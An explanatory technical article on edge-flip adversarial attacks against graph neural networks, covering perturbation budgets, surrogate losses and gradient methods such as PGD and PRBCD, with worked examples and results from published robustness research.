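# Search-based and gradient-based attacks on graph neural networks under a perturbation budget

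## What does it mean to attack a graph neural network by changing its edges?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for network data. It computes a prediction for each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. The links between nodes, called edges, are part of its input, so anyone who can add or remove them can influence its output. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a survey by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections with several high-credit customers to evade the fraud detector in a credit-scoring system. A few well-chosen changes can be enough to mislead the model, but finding them is hard because there are so many possible combinations. Researchers have built attacks that follow gradients and attacks that search by trial and error, but it is still unclear how close either comes to the worst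 possible damage.

### From a citation network to a prediction

The usual test case is a citation network, in which each node is a paper and each edge is a citation between two papers. Cora-ML, which is used throughout this literature, has 2,810 machine-learning papers and 7,981 edges. Each paper is labeled with one of seven subfields and has a feature vector of 1,433 numbers that records which words occur in its title and abstract.

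The input consists of two matrices. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every paper. Aᵤᵥ is 1 if papers u and v are linked and 0 otherwise. Most work ignores the direction of a citation, which makes A symmetric. The feature matrix X has one row per paper. In node classification, some nodes have known labels and the model has to predict the rest. Links help because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject.

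The most common victim in attack experiments is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers it computes

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ )

Each row of Z gives one node's probabilities for the classes. W₀ and W₁ are weight matrices that training adjusts, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one. The graph enters only through Â, a rescaled version of A:

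Âᵤᵥ = 1 / √( (dᵤ + 1)(dᵥ + 1) ) if u and v share a link or are the same node, and 0 otherwise

Here dᵤ is the degree of node u, which is the number of links it has, and the added 1 counts a link from each node to itself. Multiplying by Â replaces every node's numbers with a weighted sum of its own numbers and its neighbours'. The model does this twice, so its prediction for a paper depends on papers up to two links away.

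Adding one edge can be enough to flip a prediction. Suppose a paper v has two neighbours, all three papers have two links each, and the model is simplified to a single round of averaging. Every weight in v's sum is then 1/√(3 × 3), or 1/3. If each of the three papers has a score of +1 in favour of v's true subject over its closest rival, the sum is +1 and the model classifies v correctly. An attacker now links v to a paper w on the rival subject, which also had two links and has a score of −4. Both v and w now have three links, so w enters the sum with weight 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25 and contributes −1. That alone would bring the total to zero, but v's higher degree also reduces the other weights. v's own weight falls from 0.33 to 0.25, and each old neighbour's falls from 0.33 to 0.29. The original three papers now contribute 0.83 instead of 1, so the total is −0.17 and the prediction flips.

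The damage can spread further in the full model. The neighbours of w now feed into v through the second layer, and v has less weight in the sums of its old neighbours. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, calculated these effects exactly for a GCN without the ReLU step. Changing an edge creates or destroys some two-step paths and reweights others that pass through either of its ends, and each affected entry of Â² takes constant time to update. Their attack, Nettack, uses these fast updates to score candidate edges one at a time.

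The same arithmetic suggests that well-connected nodes should be harder to attack. If v had a hundred links, w would enter with a weight of about 0.05, alongside a hundred existing neighbours of similar weight. Zügner and colleagues found a modest difference. After Nettack, 0.3% of target nodes with one to five links kept their correct label, compared with 5% of those with a hundred or more. But they had allowed each target as many changes as its degree plus two, so the well-connected nodes faced far more changes.

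### The attack as an optimisation problem

An edge flip adds an edge that is absent or removes one that is present. To write down a whole set of flips, the attacker uses a symmetric matrix P of zeros and ones, the same size as A, with Pᵢⱼ = 1 for each pair of nodes to flip. The changed graph is A ⊕ P, where ⊕ is the exclusive-or operation (XOR): an entry of A stays as it is where P has a 0 and switches where P has a 1. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, state the attack in this form. With f for the model, yᵢ for the true label of node i and T for the set of nodes under attack, the attacker wants to

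maximise Σ_{i ∈ T} 1[ f(A ⊕ P, X)ᵢ ≠ yᵢ ] subject to Σ_{i < j} Pᵢⱼ ≤ Δ

The bracket equals 1 for a misclassified node and 0 for a correctly classified one. Δ is the perturbation budget, the largest number of flips allowed. It is usually a fraction ε of an edge count, but which edges are counted varies between papers.

Even a single change per target node can mislead a graph neural network. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested six established attacks with this budget on Cora, a smaller relative of Cora-ML. Each attack made a GCN misclassify between 26% and 32% of the targets it had previously classified correctly, compared with 13% for a crude baseline that picks nodes by degree and features. These rates do not apply directly to an average node because Ngo and colleagues deliberately mixed easy and hard targets: a fifth were the nodes already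 closest to being misclassified, and another fifth were the nodes with the most links.

### What the attacker can do and know

The formula leaves several things open, and results are comparable only between attacks that settle them alike.

In an evasion attack, the model is trained on the clean graph, and the attacker then changes the graph on which it makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training. Poisoning is the harder problem because each candidate P leads to a different trained model, so evaluating P properly requires retraining. PRBCD, the gradient attack of Geisler and colleagues, is the strong baseline that later work uses most often, and it is mainly an evasion attack. So is EvA, the genetic-algorithm attack of Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025).

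Attacks also differ in how many nodes they target. A global attack aims to get as many nodes in a set misclassified as possible with one shared budget, so the attacker has to choose which nodes to use it on. Jin and colleagues call this "untargeted" when the set is all the test nodes. A targeted attack aims at one chosen node. Geisler and colleagues call this a "local" attack, which is easily confused with the local budgets that some papers use to limit changes around any single node. Zügner and colleagues tested both direct attacks, which alter the target itself, and "influencer" attacks, which alter only other nodes near it. On Cora-ML, with a GCN that they retrained after each attack, 90% of targets were correctly classified on the clean graph, 67% after influencer attacks and 1% after direct attacks.

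The choice between gradients and search depends a good deal on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the trained weights and the labels, and can compute gradients through the model. Jin and colleagues define grey-box access as access to the training data and labels but not the weights, so the attacker trains a substitute model and attacks that, hoping the same changes will work on the original. A black-box attacker can only submit graphs and see the model's outputs. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, divide black-box access further, according to whether the outputs include confidence scores or just labels. Ngo and colleagues point out that white-box access is often unrealistic, but Geisler and colleagues assume it because a defender who wants to know the worst case should grant the attacker every advantage.

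The remaining choice is whether the training graph includes the test nodes. In the transductive setting, it includes their features and links but not their labels. In the inductive setting, the model first sees these nodes at test time. Many common benchmark graphs were built for transductive learning, but Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, argue against using the transductive setting for evasion tests, because a model could memorise the clean graph and ignore the attacker's changes.

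### How many attacks there are

Cora-ML's 2,810 papers form 2,810 × 2,809 / 2 = 3,946,645 pairs, and each pair is a possible flip. Only 7,981 of them are edges, about one in 500, so nearly all possible flips are additions. With a budget of one, an attacker could try every flip, which would take 3.9 million runs of the model. Two flips allow 7.8 trillion combinations, and ten flips allow roughly 2.5 × 10⁵⁹. At a billion runs per second, trying every ten-flip combination would take about 8 × 10⁴² years. Ten flips is still a small budget, since 5% of the graph's edges comes to 399 flips. The number of ways to choose 399 flips has 1,766 digits.

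An attacker can discard some of these combinations as obviously useless. If the attack targets 281 papers, a tenth of the total, and the attacker considers only pairs that include at least one of them, 749,989 pairs remain, which still give about 1.6 × 10⁵² sets of ten. Geisler and colleagues note that problems of this kind are often NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

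Larger graphs make matters worse, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. These are the graphs on which most of the comparisons between gradient and search attacks run:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Node pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (citations) | 2,810 | 7,981 | 3.9 million |
| Citeseer (citations) | 3,312 | 4,732 | 5.5 million |
| PubMed (citations) | 19,717 | 44,338 | 194 million |
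| Amazon-Photo (products bought together) | 7,650 | 238,162 | 29 million |
| Amazon-Computers (products bought together) | 13,752 | 491,722 | 95 million |
| ogbn-arxiv (citations) | about 169,300 | about 1.17 million | 14.3 billion |

The counts for the first five graphs come from Akhondzadeh and colleagues. The two Amazon edge counts appear to count each link twice, once in each direction, which would make the true numbers 119,081 and 245,861. The ogbn-arxiv edge count follows from the storage sizes that Geisler and colleagues list, 23.32 megabytes at 20 bytes per edge. Stored as a full matrix with an entry for every ordered pair of nodes, the same graph takes up 114.71 gigabytes, a serious obstacle for any method that needs a number for every possible flip. The same percentage budget can also mean a different number of flips in different papers, because papers use different versions of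 a graph. Zügner and colleagues, for example, keep only the largest connected part of Citeseer, with 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges.

### Why accuracy gives no direction

Machine learning usually handles a huge search space by following a gradient. An attacker trying to lower accuracy can't do this directly, because edges are either present or absent and accuracy changes only in jumps. With 281 test papers, accuracy moves in steps of 0.36 percentage points, and only when some paper's top-scoring class changes. Even if the attacker could add a thousandth of an edge, accuracy would almost always stay the same. Its derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the attacker can't use it to choose among the 3.9 million possible flips.

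Gradient attacks need a smoother quantity in its place, called a surrogate loss. Most surrogate losses build on either the margin or cross-entropy. The margin of a node is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. It is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong, whether computed from probabilities or from the raw scores before softmax. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the model's probability for the true class. It is also the usual training loss. Kipf and Welling, for example, train the GCN by minimising its sum over the labelled nodes.

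Suppose a model gives a paper probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, with the true class first. The margin is 0.20 and the cross-entropy is 0.69. If flipping an edge shifts the probabilities to 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18, the margin drops to 0.02 and the cross-entropy rises to 0.87. Accuracy has not changed, but both measures show that the paper is now close to being misclassified. Another small shift, to 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20, makes the model get it wrong. After that, the attacker gains nothing by lowering the true-class probability further, but doing so still increases the cross-entropy, which reaches 4.6 at a probability of 0.01.

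When Geisler and colleagues ran global attacks on large graphs, cross-entropy often rose without accuracy falling. On PubMed, with a budget of 1% of the edges, the cross-entropy attack used much of that budget on nodes the model already misclassified. They proposed losses that concentrate on nodes near the decision boundary, including the tanh-margin loss, which levels off for nodes far from it.

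The attacker can approach this problem in two ways. A gradient-based attack relaxes the problem by letting each entry of P take any value from 0 to 1 and replacing accuracy with a smooth loss. It then follows the gradient and converts the result back into whole flips. A search-based attack keeps P binary, runs the model on many candidate sets of flips, and builds new candidates from those that do the most damage.

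## How is the perturbation budget set, and how much does it allow?

On Cora-ML, a budget of ε = 5% can mean 399 edge flips, 75 or 39, depending on which edges the authors count.

### What the percentage refers to

The simplest convention, common in older global attacks, sets the budget as a fraction of all the edges in the graph. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives 5% as the usual upper limit. This budget is generous when only some of the nodes are under attack, because the attacker can use all of it near them. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore count only the edges that touch an attacked node. Gosch and colleagues, in their paper on adversarial training, add up the degrees of the attacked nodes and halve the total. They use this budget for both PRBCD and LRBCD, a version of PRBCD with extra limits on each node.

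In the table, m is the number of edges in the graph, T is the set of attacked nodes, dᵤ is the degree of node u, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

| Budget | Formula | 5% on Cora-ML with 281 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of all edges | ⌊ε · m⌋ | 399 flips |
| Fraction of edges touching the targets | ⌊ε · (number of edges with an end in T)⌋ | 75 flips |
| Fraction of half the targets' summed degree | ⌊ε · ½ Σ_{u ∈ T} dᵤ⌋ | 39 flips |
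| Fixed number per target | k flips for each node | not a percentage |

The example assumes that the 281 targets are a random tenth of the papers, chosen without regard to degree, and that each of the 7,981 links counts once. Both ends of a link are among the other 90% of papers 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The other 19% of links, about 1,517, touch a target, and 5% of that is 75.8. For the last percentage budget, the average paper has 2 × 7,981 / 2,810 = 5.68 links, so the targets' degrees sum to about 1,596. Half of that is 798, 5% of which is 39.9. A particular draw of targets would give slightly different numbers.

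If every node is a target, all three percentages give the same budget. If the targets are a random fraction p of the nodes, the budgets are in the ratio 1 : 2p − p² : p. For small p, counting the edges that touch the targets therefore allows almost twice as many flips as halving their summed degree. With a tenth of the nodes under attack, 5% of the edges that touch the targets, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues count them, equals 9.5% of half the summed degree, which Gosch and colleagues use. Comparing accuracies from two papers at the same ε is therefore risky, although the difference doesn't matter within a single experiment that gives both attacks the same number of flips.

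Double counting can introduce another factor of two, because flipping an undirected edge changes two entries of the adjacency matrix. Liu and colleagues allow for this by letting up to 2Δ entries change, while Ngo and colleagues count only one half of the matrix. Gosch and colleagues write that 5% of Cora-ML's edges is 798 changes. That is twice 399, so they seem to have counted each edge in both directions. The formula in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' paper sums over the whole symmetric matrix, which, taken literally, would cut the 75 flips to 37. But their algorithm stores each candidate attack as a list of 75 positions from one half of the matrix, so it can make 75 flips, or fewer if the list repeats a position.

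Percentage budgets don't work when an attack has a single target. If the target is a paper with five links, 5% of them is 0.25 links, which rounds down to zero. The budget for a targeted attack is therefore usually a fixed number of flips, such as the single flip that Ngo and colleagues allow, or a number tied to the target's degree.

With 281 target papers, 39 flips is about one for every seven targets, 75 is about one for every four, and 399 is more than one per target. If every flip changed one correct prediction to a wrong one, 39 flips would lower accuracy by 14 percentage points and 75 flips by 27. Accuracy could fall further, because a flip can link two targets from different subjects and make the model misclassify both, and it can also affect papers two links away.

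### Limits on each node

A global budget limits the total number of flips but not where they go. According to Gosch and colleagues, most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than three links. An attacker can replace the whole neighbourhood of a paper with two links by removing both and adding two links to papers on another subject. This takes four flips, about 1% of a budget of 399. When Gosch and colleagues ran PRBCD, a gradient attack, against a GCN on Cora-ML with global budgets of 10% and 25%, most of the nodes it successfully attacked had received more changes than they originally had links.

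Their remedy is a local budget for each node. On most graphs they set it at half the node's degree, rounded down:

Δᵤ = ⌊dᵤ / 2⌋

On ogbn-arxiv, each node's local budget is a quarter of its degree. A flip between u and v counts against the local budgets of both nodes, and LRBCD enforces the limits by accepting flips in order of their weight until a budget runs out. On Cora-ML, a paper with ten links can gain or lose five. A paper with two or three links can change by one, and a paper with a single link can't change at all, so the attacker can only reach it through its neighbours. Since most Cora-ML papers have fewer than three links, most of them get one flip or none.

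Limiting the changes at each node, as LRBCD does, weakens the attack considerably. With a global budget of 25%, a GCN on Cora-ML kept 48.5% accuracy under LRBCD, against 38.0% under PRBCD. Whether the per-node limit is realistic depends on the application. It protects poorly connected nodes most, but in a real network a new paper or account may easily gain several links in a short time.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues define the local budget slightly differently, as a cap of 50% on the growth of a node's degree. The two rules are the same for added edges but differ when an attacker swaps one neighbour for another, which Gosch and colleagues count as two changes even though the node's degree stays the same. To meet the cap, EvA drops excess flips and keeps those that occur most often among its current candidates.

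Local budgets also matter for defence. In adversarial training, a model learns from graphs that an attack has altered, so the budget determines what it learns to withstand. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, a model that learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance, on a small social network known as the Karate Club. Without local budgets, it became very robust to changed edges by learning to ignore edges almost completely, even though a graph model is meant to use them. With local budgets, it became robust and still used the edges. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, similarly argue that large perturbations can alter a node so drastically that its old label is no longer useful for training. They say this is why most adversarial training uses fairly low budgets.

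### What a flip costs, and how few are enough

All these budgets treat every flip as equally expensive. For a real attacker they may not be: a link to an account the attacker owns is easier to create than one that needs a stranger's consent. Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, give each flip a price. Their attacker targets one node v, and sᵤ is 1 if the attacker flips the pair (v, u) and 0 otherwise. The attack must satisfy two limits:

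Σᵤ sᵤ ≤ B and Σᵤ cᵤ sᵤ ≤ C

B is the largest number of flips, cᵤ is the cost of flipping the pair, and C is the limit on total cost. Choosing the flips resembles the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pick the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The single most damaging flip may be a poor choice if its cost is high enough that two other flips would fit in its place and do more damage together.

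Wang and colleagues had no data on real costs, so they assigned each flip a random cost between 1 and 5. On citation graphs, their default limits were B = 5 flips and a total cost of C = 25. Five flips can never cost more than 25, so the cost limit had no effect in most of their experiments. When they varied C alone, the success rate levelled off once C reached five times B, because the attacker could then afford any set of B flips. At lower values of C, allowing more flips sometimes didn't help. On Citeseer with C = 20, for example, raising B from four to six didn't improve the attack. The experiments show how costs would enter the problem, but provide little evidence about what real attackers could afford.

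Another approach is to look for the smallest budget that works. In their targeted experiments, Akhondzadeh and colleagues attack each node with one flip, then two, and so on up to ten, stopping when the prediction changes. This gives each node its own score instead of one accuracy figure for the whole graph. But the score is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because an attack that succeeds with four flips may have missed a set of three that also works. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is.

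### Does a small change keep the right answer the same?

A budget can describe what an attacker is able to do, but it is also meant to keep the correct labels unchanged. This second purpose comes from research on images, where an adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that a person hardly notices. The correct label clearly stays the same, so if the model's answer changes, the model is wrong. People can't judge by eye whether 399 flips matter in a network of 2,810 papers, so researchers assume that a small number of flips leaves each node's true class intact.

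Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested this assumption and found that it often fails. Nobody knows the exact process that produced the labels and links in a real graph, so they tested it on artificial graphs generated by a process they defined. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. The probability of a link is 0.63% between two nodes of the same class and 0.15% between nodes of different classes, values chosen to match Cora. Each node also has 21 random numerical features whose averages differ between the classes. A parameter K sets the distance between these averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise. When K is low, the features reveal little about a node's class, while a high K makes them sufficient to classify the node without using links.

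Since the process is known, so is the best possible classifier. This Bayes classifier predicts the more probable class given the features, the links and the labels of the other nodes. Gosch and colleagues count a node's true class as changed when the Bayes classifier's prediction changes.

The link probabilities explain why a few flips can do this. A link to a member of a class is 0.63 / 0.15 = 4.2 times as likely if the node also belongs to that class. Suppose a node has three links to its own class and one to the other. One of the three cancels the opposing link, and the other two give odds of 4.2 × 4.2, or about 18 to 1, in favour of its own class. If the attacker adds one link to the other class, the odds fall to 4.2 to 1. A second added link makes them even, and a third makes them 4.2 to 1 against. With K = 1, the features of a typical node favour its own class by only about 1.6 to 1,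 which is too little to reverse this. After three flips, the other class is therefore the better guess.

For each K, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs and added 1,000 new nodes to each, one at a time. They linked each new node to members of the other class and recorded how often its true class changed:

| Flips per node | K = 1 | K = 1.5 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
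| 2 | 25.7% | 19.8% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 38.2% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Node's degree | 55.4% | 49.1% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Node's degree + 2 | 99.4% | 92.9% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

At K = 1, the best classifier gets 68.4% of nodes right from the features alone and 91.7% with the edges as well, so the edges matter a great deal. The budget used for Nettack, a node's degree plus two, can change the true class of nearly every node there. At K = 5, the best classifier gets 99.3% right from the features alone, and the same budget can change the true class of fewer than one node in ten.

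A model that keeps its prediction after the true class has changed looks robust but is wrong. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. With K = 0.5 and a budget equal to each node's degree, it made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the most similar nodes of the other class. Under Nettack, the share was 11.4%. They saw a similar pattern on Cora-ML, where a GCN's prediction for a typical paper with a single link survived more than ten added links to papers from another class. They had no Bayes classifier for Cora-ML, so they could only conjecture that some of this robustness is over-robustness.

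Other safeguards can also fail. Nettack keeps the graph's degree distribution roughly unchanged so that the attack is hard to notice. But an attacker could rewire the whole graph without changing any node's degree, by repeatedly picking two edges and swapping their endpoints.

The strength of the objection depends on what "true class" means. Gosch and colleagues mean the class that the altered graph makes most probable. In a citation network, the term could also mean the paper's actual topic, which a false citation doesn't change. Similarly, a fraudster who acquires respectable contacts is still a fraudster. Under this second definition, every successful attack causes a real error, however large the budget. The objection still matters for judging the model, because if the altered graph would mislead even the best possible classifier, the error is little evidence of a weakness specific to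 GNNs.

The objection is also weaker for attacks that spread their flips across many nodes. With 75 flips for 281 papers, most targets would receive one flip or none, and at K = 1 a single flip changed the true class of only 9.1% of nodes. But an attacker doesn't choose nodes at random, and the nodes that are easiest to push across the model's decision boundary are probably often those whose true class is also in doubt. A local budget helps because it prevents the large changes to single nodes for which the figures are worst.

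The budgets can still be useful for comparing models. Gosch and colleagues found that under strong attacks, the robustness ranking of models stayed the same whether or not they corrected for changed classes, but under weak attacks it could change considerably.

### The same percentage on different graphs

The same ε allows far more flips per node on a dense graph than on a sparse one. The next table uses the convention of Akhondzadeh and colleagues at 5%, again with a random tenth of the nodes under attack. It counts each link in the two Amazon graphs once.

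| Graph | Average degree | Flips at 5% | Flips per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.9 | 44 | 0.14 |
| PubMed | 4.5 | 421 | 0.21 |
| Cora-ML | 5.7 | 75 | 0.27 |
| Amazon-Photo | 31.1 | 1,131 | 1.48 |
| Amazon-Computers | 35.8 | 2,335 | 1.70 |

The attacker has one flip for every seven targets on Citeseer and almost two flips per target on Amazon-Computers. Both budgets are the same percentage of the graph's links, which is partly fair, since one new neighbour has less influence on a node that already has thirty. But the number of links varies widely between nodes, so an attacker on a dense graph can ignore the well-connected nodes and use the budget on those with few links. Unlike a global percentage, a local budget tied to each node's degree would limit this.

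A percentage budget can allow unrealistically many changes on a very large graph. ogbn-arxiv has 1.17 million citations, so 5% of all edges is about 58,000 flips, and an attacker probably could not forge that many citations unnoticed. Akhondzadeh and colleagues consider the percentages used on Cora-ML unrealistic for this graph, so they also test 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. Even 0.1% of all edges is about 1,200 flips, three times as many as 5% of all edges allows on Cora-ML.

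Geisler and colleagues also point out that the choice of nodes to attack matters more when the percentage is smaller. With 1,200 flips and about 169,300 papers, the attacker has to leave almost every paper unchanged.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tried limiting where the attacker can act. They compare this to someone buying 1,000 accounts on a social network to influence other users. Their attacker controls 1,000 random nodes of ogbn-arxiv and tries to get 1,500 target nodes misclassified. Requiring every flip to involve a controlled node reduces the number of possible flips from 14.3 billion to about 169 million.

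## How do gradient-based attacks choose edges?

Gradient attacks estimate the effect of every candidate flip at once by calculating how the loss would change if each link became slightly stronger or weaker. They then either make the most promising flips one at a time or adjust many flips together.

### One flip at a time

A citation is either present or absent, but the GCN formula also works for a link of weight 0.5, as long as each node's degree is the sum of its link weights. Take the earlier example of paper v, which has a score of +1 for its true subject until the attacker links it to a rival paper w with a score of −4. If the new link has weight p, v's score is

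1/(3 + p) + 2/√(3(3 + p)) − 4p/(3 + p)

The three terms come from v itself, its two existing neighbours and w. The score is 1 at p = 0, 0.33 at p = 0.5 and −0.17 at p = 1. Its slope at p = 0 is −1.56, so the attacker can tell, without adding the link, that it would lower the score. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes these slopes for all 3.9 million node pairs in Cora-ML in a single pass.

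For an existing edge, the attacker needs the effect of weakening it, so the sign is reversed. If L is the surrogate loss that the attacker wants to raise, the score of a flip is

gᵤᵥ = (1 − 2Aᵤᵥ) · ∂L/∂Aᵤᵥ

The factor in brackets is +1 for an absent edge and −1 for a present one. A greedy attack makes the flip with the highest score, recalculates the gradient on the changed graph, and repeats until the budget runs out. GradArgmax, one of the attacks that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2018, works this way. Nettack is also greedy, but it recalculates a simplified model's output for each candidate flip instead of using a gradient. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, uses gradients for poisoning. It treats the graph as a setting of the training process and calculates how the loss after training depends on each edge.

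Greedy attacks are simple but slow. With a budget of 399 flips on Cora-ML, the attacker needs 399 gradients, each covering millions of node pairs. An early flip can also become a poor choice after later ones, and greedy attacks rarely undo it. The slope is only reliable for tiny changes. In the example, it predicts a score of −0.56 for the full link, but the actual score is −0.17.

### Adjusting all the flips together

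Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, gave every possible flip a value between 0 and 1 and optimised all the values at once. Their method is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves the values p in the direction that raises the loss, then brings them back within the budget:

p ← Π( p + α ∇L(p) )

α is the step size and Π is the projection. The attacker can read each value as the probability of making that flip, so the budget becomes a limit on the expected number of flips, Σp ≤ Δ. The projection finds the closest set of values that respects this limit and keeps every value between 0 and 1. If clipping the values to that range already brings their sum within Δ, nothing more is necessary. Otherwise the projection subtracts the same amount λ from every value before clipping, and chooses λ so that the result sums to exactly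 Δ.

Suppose a gradient step leaves four flips with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and the budget is 1. The values sum to 2.2. If the smallest drops to zero, the other three must satisfy 2.1 − 3λ = 1, which gives λ ≈ 0.367:

| Before projection | After subtracting 0.367 | After clipping at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| 0.8 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| 0.4 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | −0.267 | 0 |

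Subtraction removes weak flips altogether, so a flip keeps some weight only if its value is large enough relative to the others. Dividing every value by 2.2 would also meet the budget, but even the weakest flip would keep some weight. With millions of flips, the attacker can't tell in advance which ones will reach zero, so λ is found by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain λ. In the example, 11 halvings locate λ to within 0.001.

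The result is still a set of probabilities, but the attacker must either make each flip or not. Xu and colleagues sample each flip with its probability, repeat this 20 times, discard the samples that exceed the budget, and keep the most damaging of the rest. Sampling can waste some of the budget. With the four probabilities above, about 26% of samples contain no flips and 25% contain too many. Geisler and colleagues therefore replace the first sample with the Δ flips with the highest probabilities, which guarantees at least one valid attack.

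Xu and colleagues attacked a GCN with a budget of 5% of all edges. On Cora, the GCN misclassified 18.2% of test papers before the attack, 25.2% after a greedy attack and 28.0% after PGD with cross-entropy. On Citeseer, the figures were 28.9%, 34.6% and 36.0%. PGD did better on both graphs, and its 200 steps needed fewer gradients than there were flips in the budget. Both methods attacked a fixed model, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the loss, which matters at least as much.

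### Why the loss matters

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can use much of its budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies, as happened on PubMed. The gradient for an edge flip is a sum over the nodes, where each term is the flip's effect on a node's margin multiplied by the slope of the loss at that margin. Cross-entropy is steepest at the most negative margins, so the nodes that are already most badly misclassified get the most weight.

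The tanh-margin loss of Geisler and colleagues is

L = (1/|T|) Σ_{i ∈ T} tanh( max_{c ≠ yᵢ} zᵢ,c − zᵢ,yᵢ )

Here zᵢ,c is the raw score of node i for class c before softmax. The expression inside tanh is the margin with its sign reversed. Tanh rises steeply around zero and levels off at −1 and +1, so the loss responds mainly to nodes near the decision boundary. With two classes, the responses are:

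| Margin in raw scores | Response of cross-entropy | Response of tanh-margin |
|---|---|---|
| +3 (confidently right) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| −3 (confidently wrong) | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy gives almost twice as much weight to an edge flip that pushes a confidently misclassified node further from the correct class as to an equally effective flip on a node at the decision boundary, although only the second flip can change the accuracy.

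Geisler and colleagues show that attacking the nodes with the smallest positive margins first is optimal under two assumptions. Nodes must not influence one another's predictions, and the number of flips a node requires must depend only on its margin and grow with it. Replacing a node with one that requires more flips then never helps. Neither assumption holds exactly, since a node's degree also affects how many flips it requires, and nodes two links apart affect each other's predictions. But for a GCN on Cora-ML, each of the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins took one flip, so the second assumption seems roughly true at small budgets.

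Geisler and colleagues tested masked cross-entropy, which averages cross-entropy over only the correctly classified nodes and so ignores a node once the model misclassifies it. This loss worked well for greedy attacks but badly for PGD because of PGD's projection step. Once a node is misclassified, the flips responsible for it no longer gain value from the gradient, but the projection keeps subtracting λ from them. Their values shrink until the model classifies the node correctly again, and this cycle can repeat for the rest of the attack. The tanh-margin loss still has a small gradient after the prediction changes, which pushes the node a safe distance past the decision boundary.

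The next table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML after each attack, with a budget of 10% of all edges. The GCN's accuracy on the clean graph was 82.7%.

| Loss | Greedy attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh-margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

PGD is slightly stronger than the greedy attack with cross-entropy, as Xu and colleagues found on Cora, but the greedy attack is stronger when each method uses its best loss. The methods then differ by at most about two percentage points, whereas changing the loss doubles the greedy attack's damage, from 9.1 to 18.6 points. A weak result from a gradient attack may therefore be due more to its loss than to its use of gradients.

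On ogbn-arxiv with budgets above 7.5%, a loss that puts more weight on confidently classified nodes produced slightly stronger attacks than the tanh-margin loss. With a budget that large, the attacker can change enough edges to target the difficult nodes too.

### PRBCD: searching in random blocks

PGD stores a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes. Geisler and colleagues put the memory it needs at about 20 gigabytes for PubMed and about a terabyte for ogbn-arxiv. Almost all of this is wasted, because the final attack uses only a tiny fraction of the pairs. PRBCD, short for projected randomized block coordinate descent, works on a random block of b candidate flips at a time and treats all others as zero. It proceeds as follows:

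1. Draw b random pairs of nodes and give each a value close to zero.
2. Run the model on the graph with these partial flips, adding p to the weight of an absent edge and subtracting p from the weight of a present one.
3. Compute the gradient for the b candidates only, and move their values in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the values so that they sum to at most Δ.
5. Replace the candidates whose values have fallen to zero with new random pairs. If more than half are still above zero, replace the half with the lowest values instead.
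6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, then stop replacing candidates and fine-tune the values with a shrinking step size.
7. Take the values from the round with the highest loss, sample whole flips from them as PGD does, and return the most damaging valid sample.

Step 5 makes PRBCD partly a search method. Geisler and colleagues describe it as survival of the fittest, since promising flips stay in the block while new candidates replace weak ones. But PRBCD still uses the gradient to determine which flips are promising, and it improves a single set of values, whereas a genetic algorithm keeps many complete attacks and combines them.

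Memory on top of the model itself grows with b, not with the number of node pairs. The block must hold more candidates than the budget allows flips, so in practice b grows roughly with the number of edges. These are the costs that Geisler and colleagues measured for global attacks on a GCN:

| Graph | Block size | Share of all node pairs | GPU memory | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 1 million | 25% | 0.34 GB | 0.12 s |
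| PubMed | 2.5 million | 1.3% | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s |
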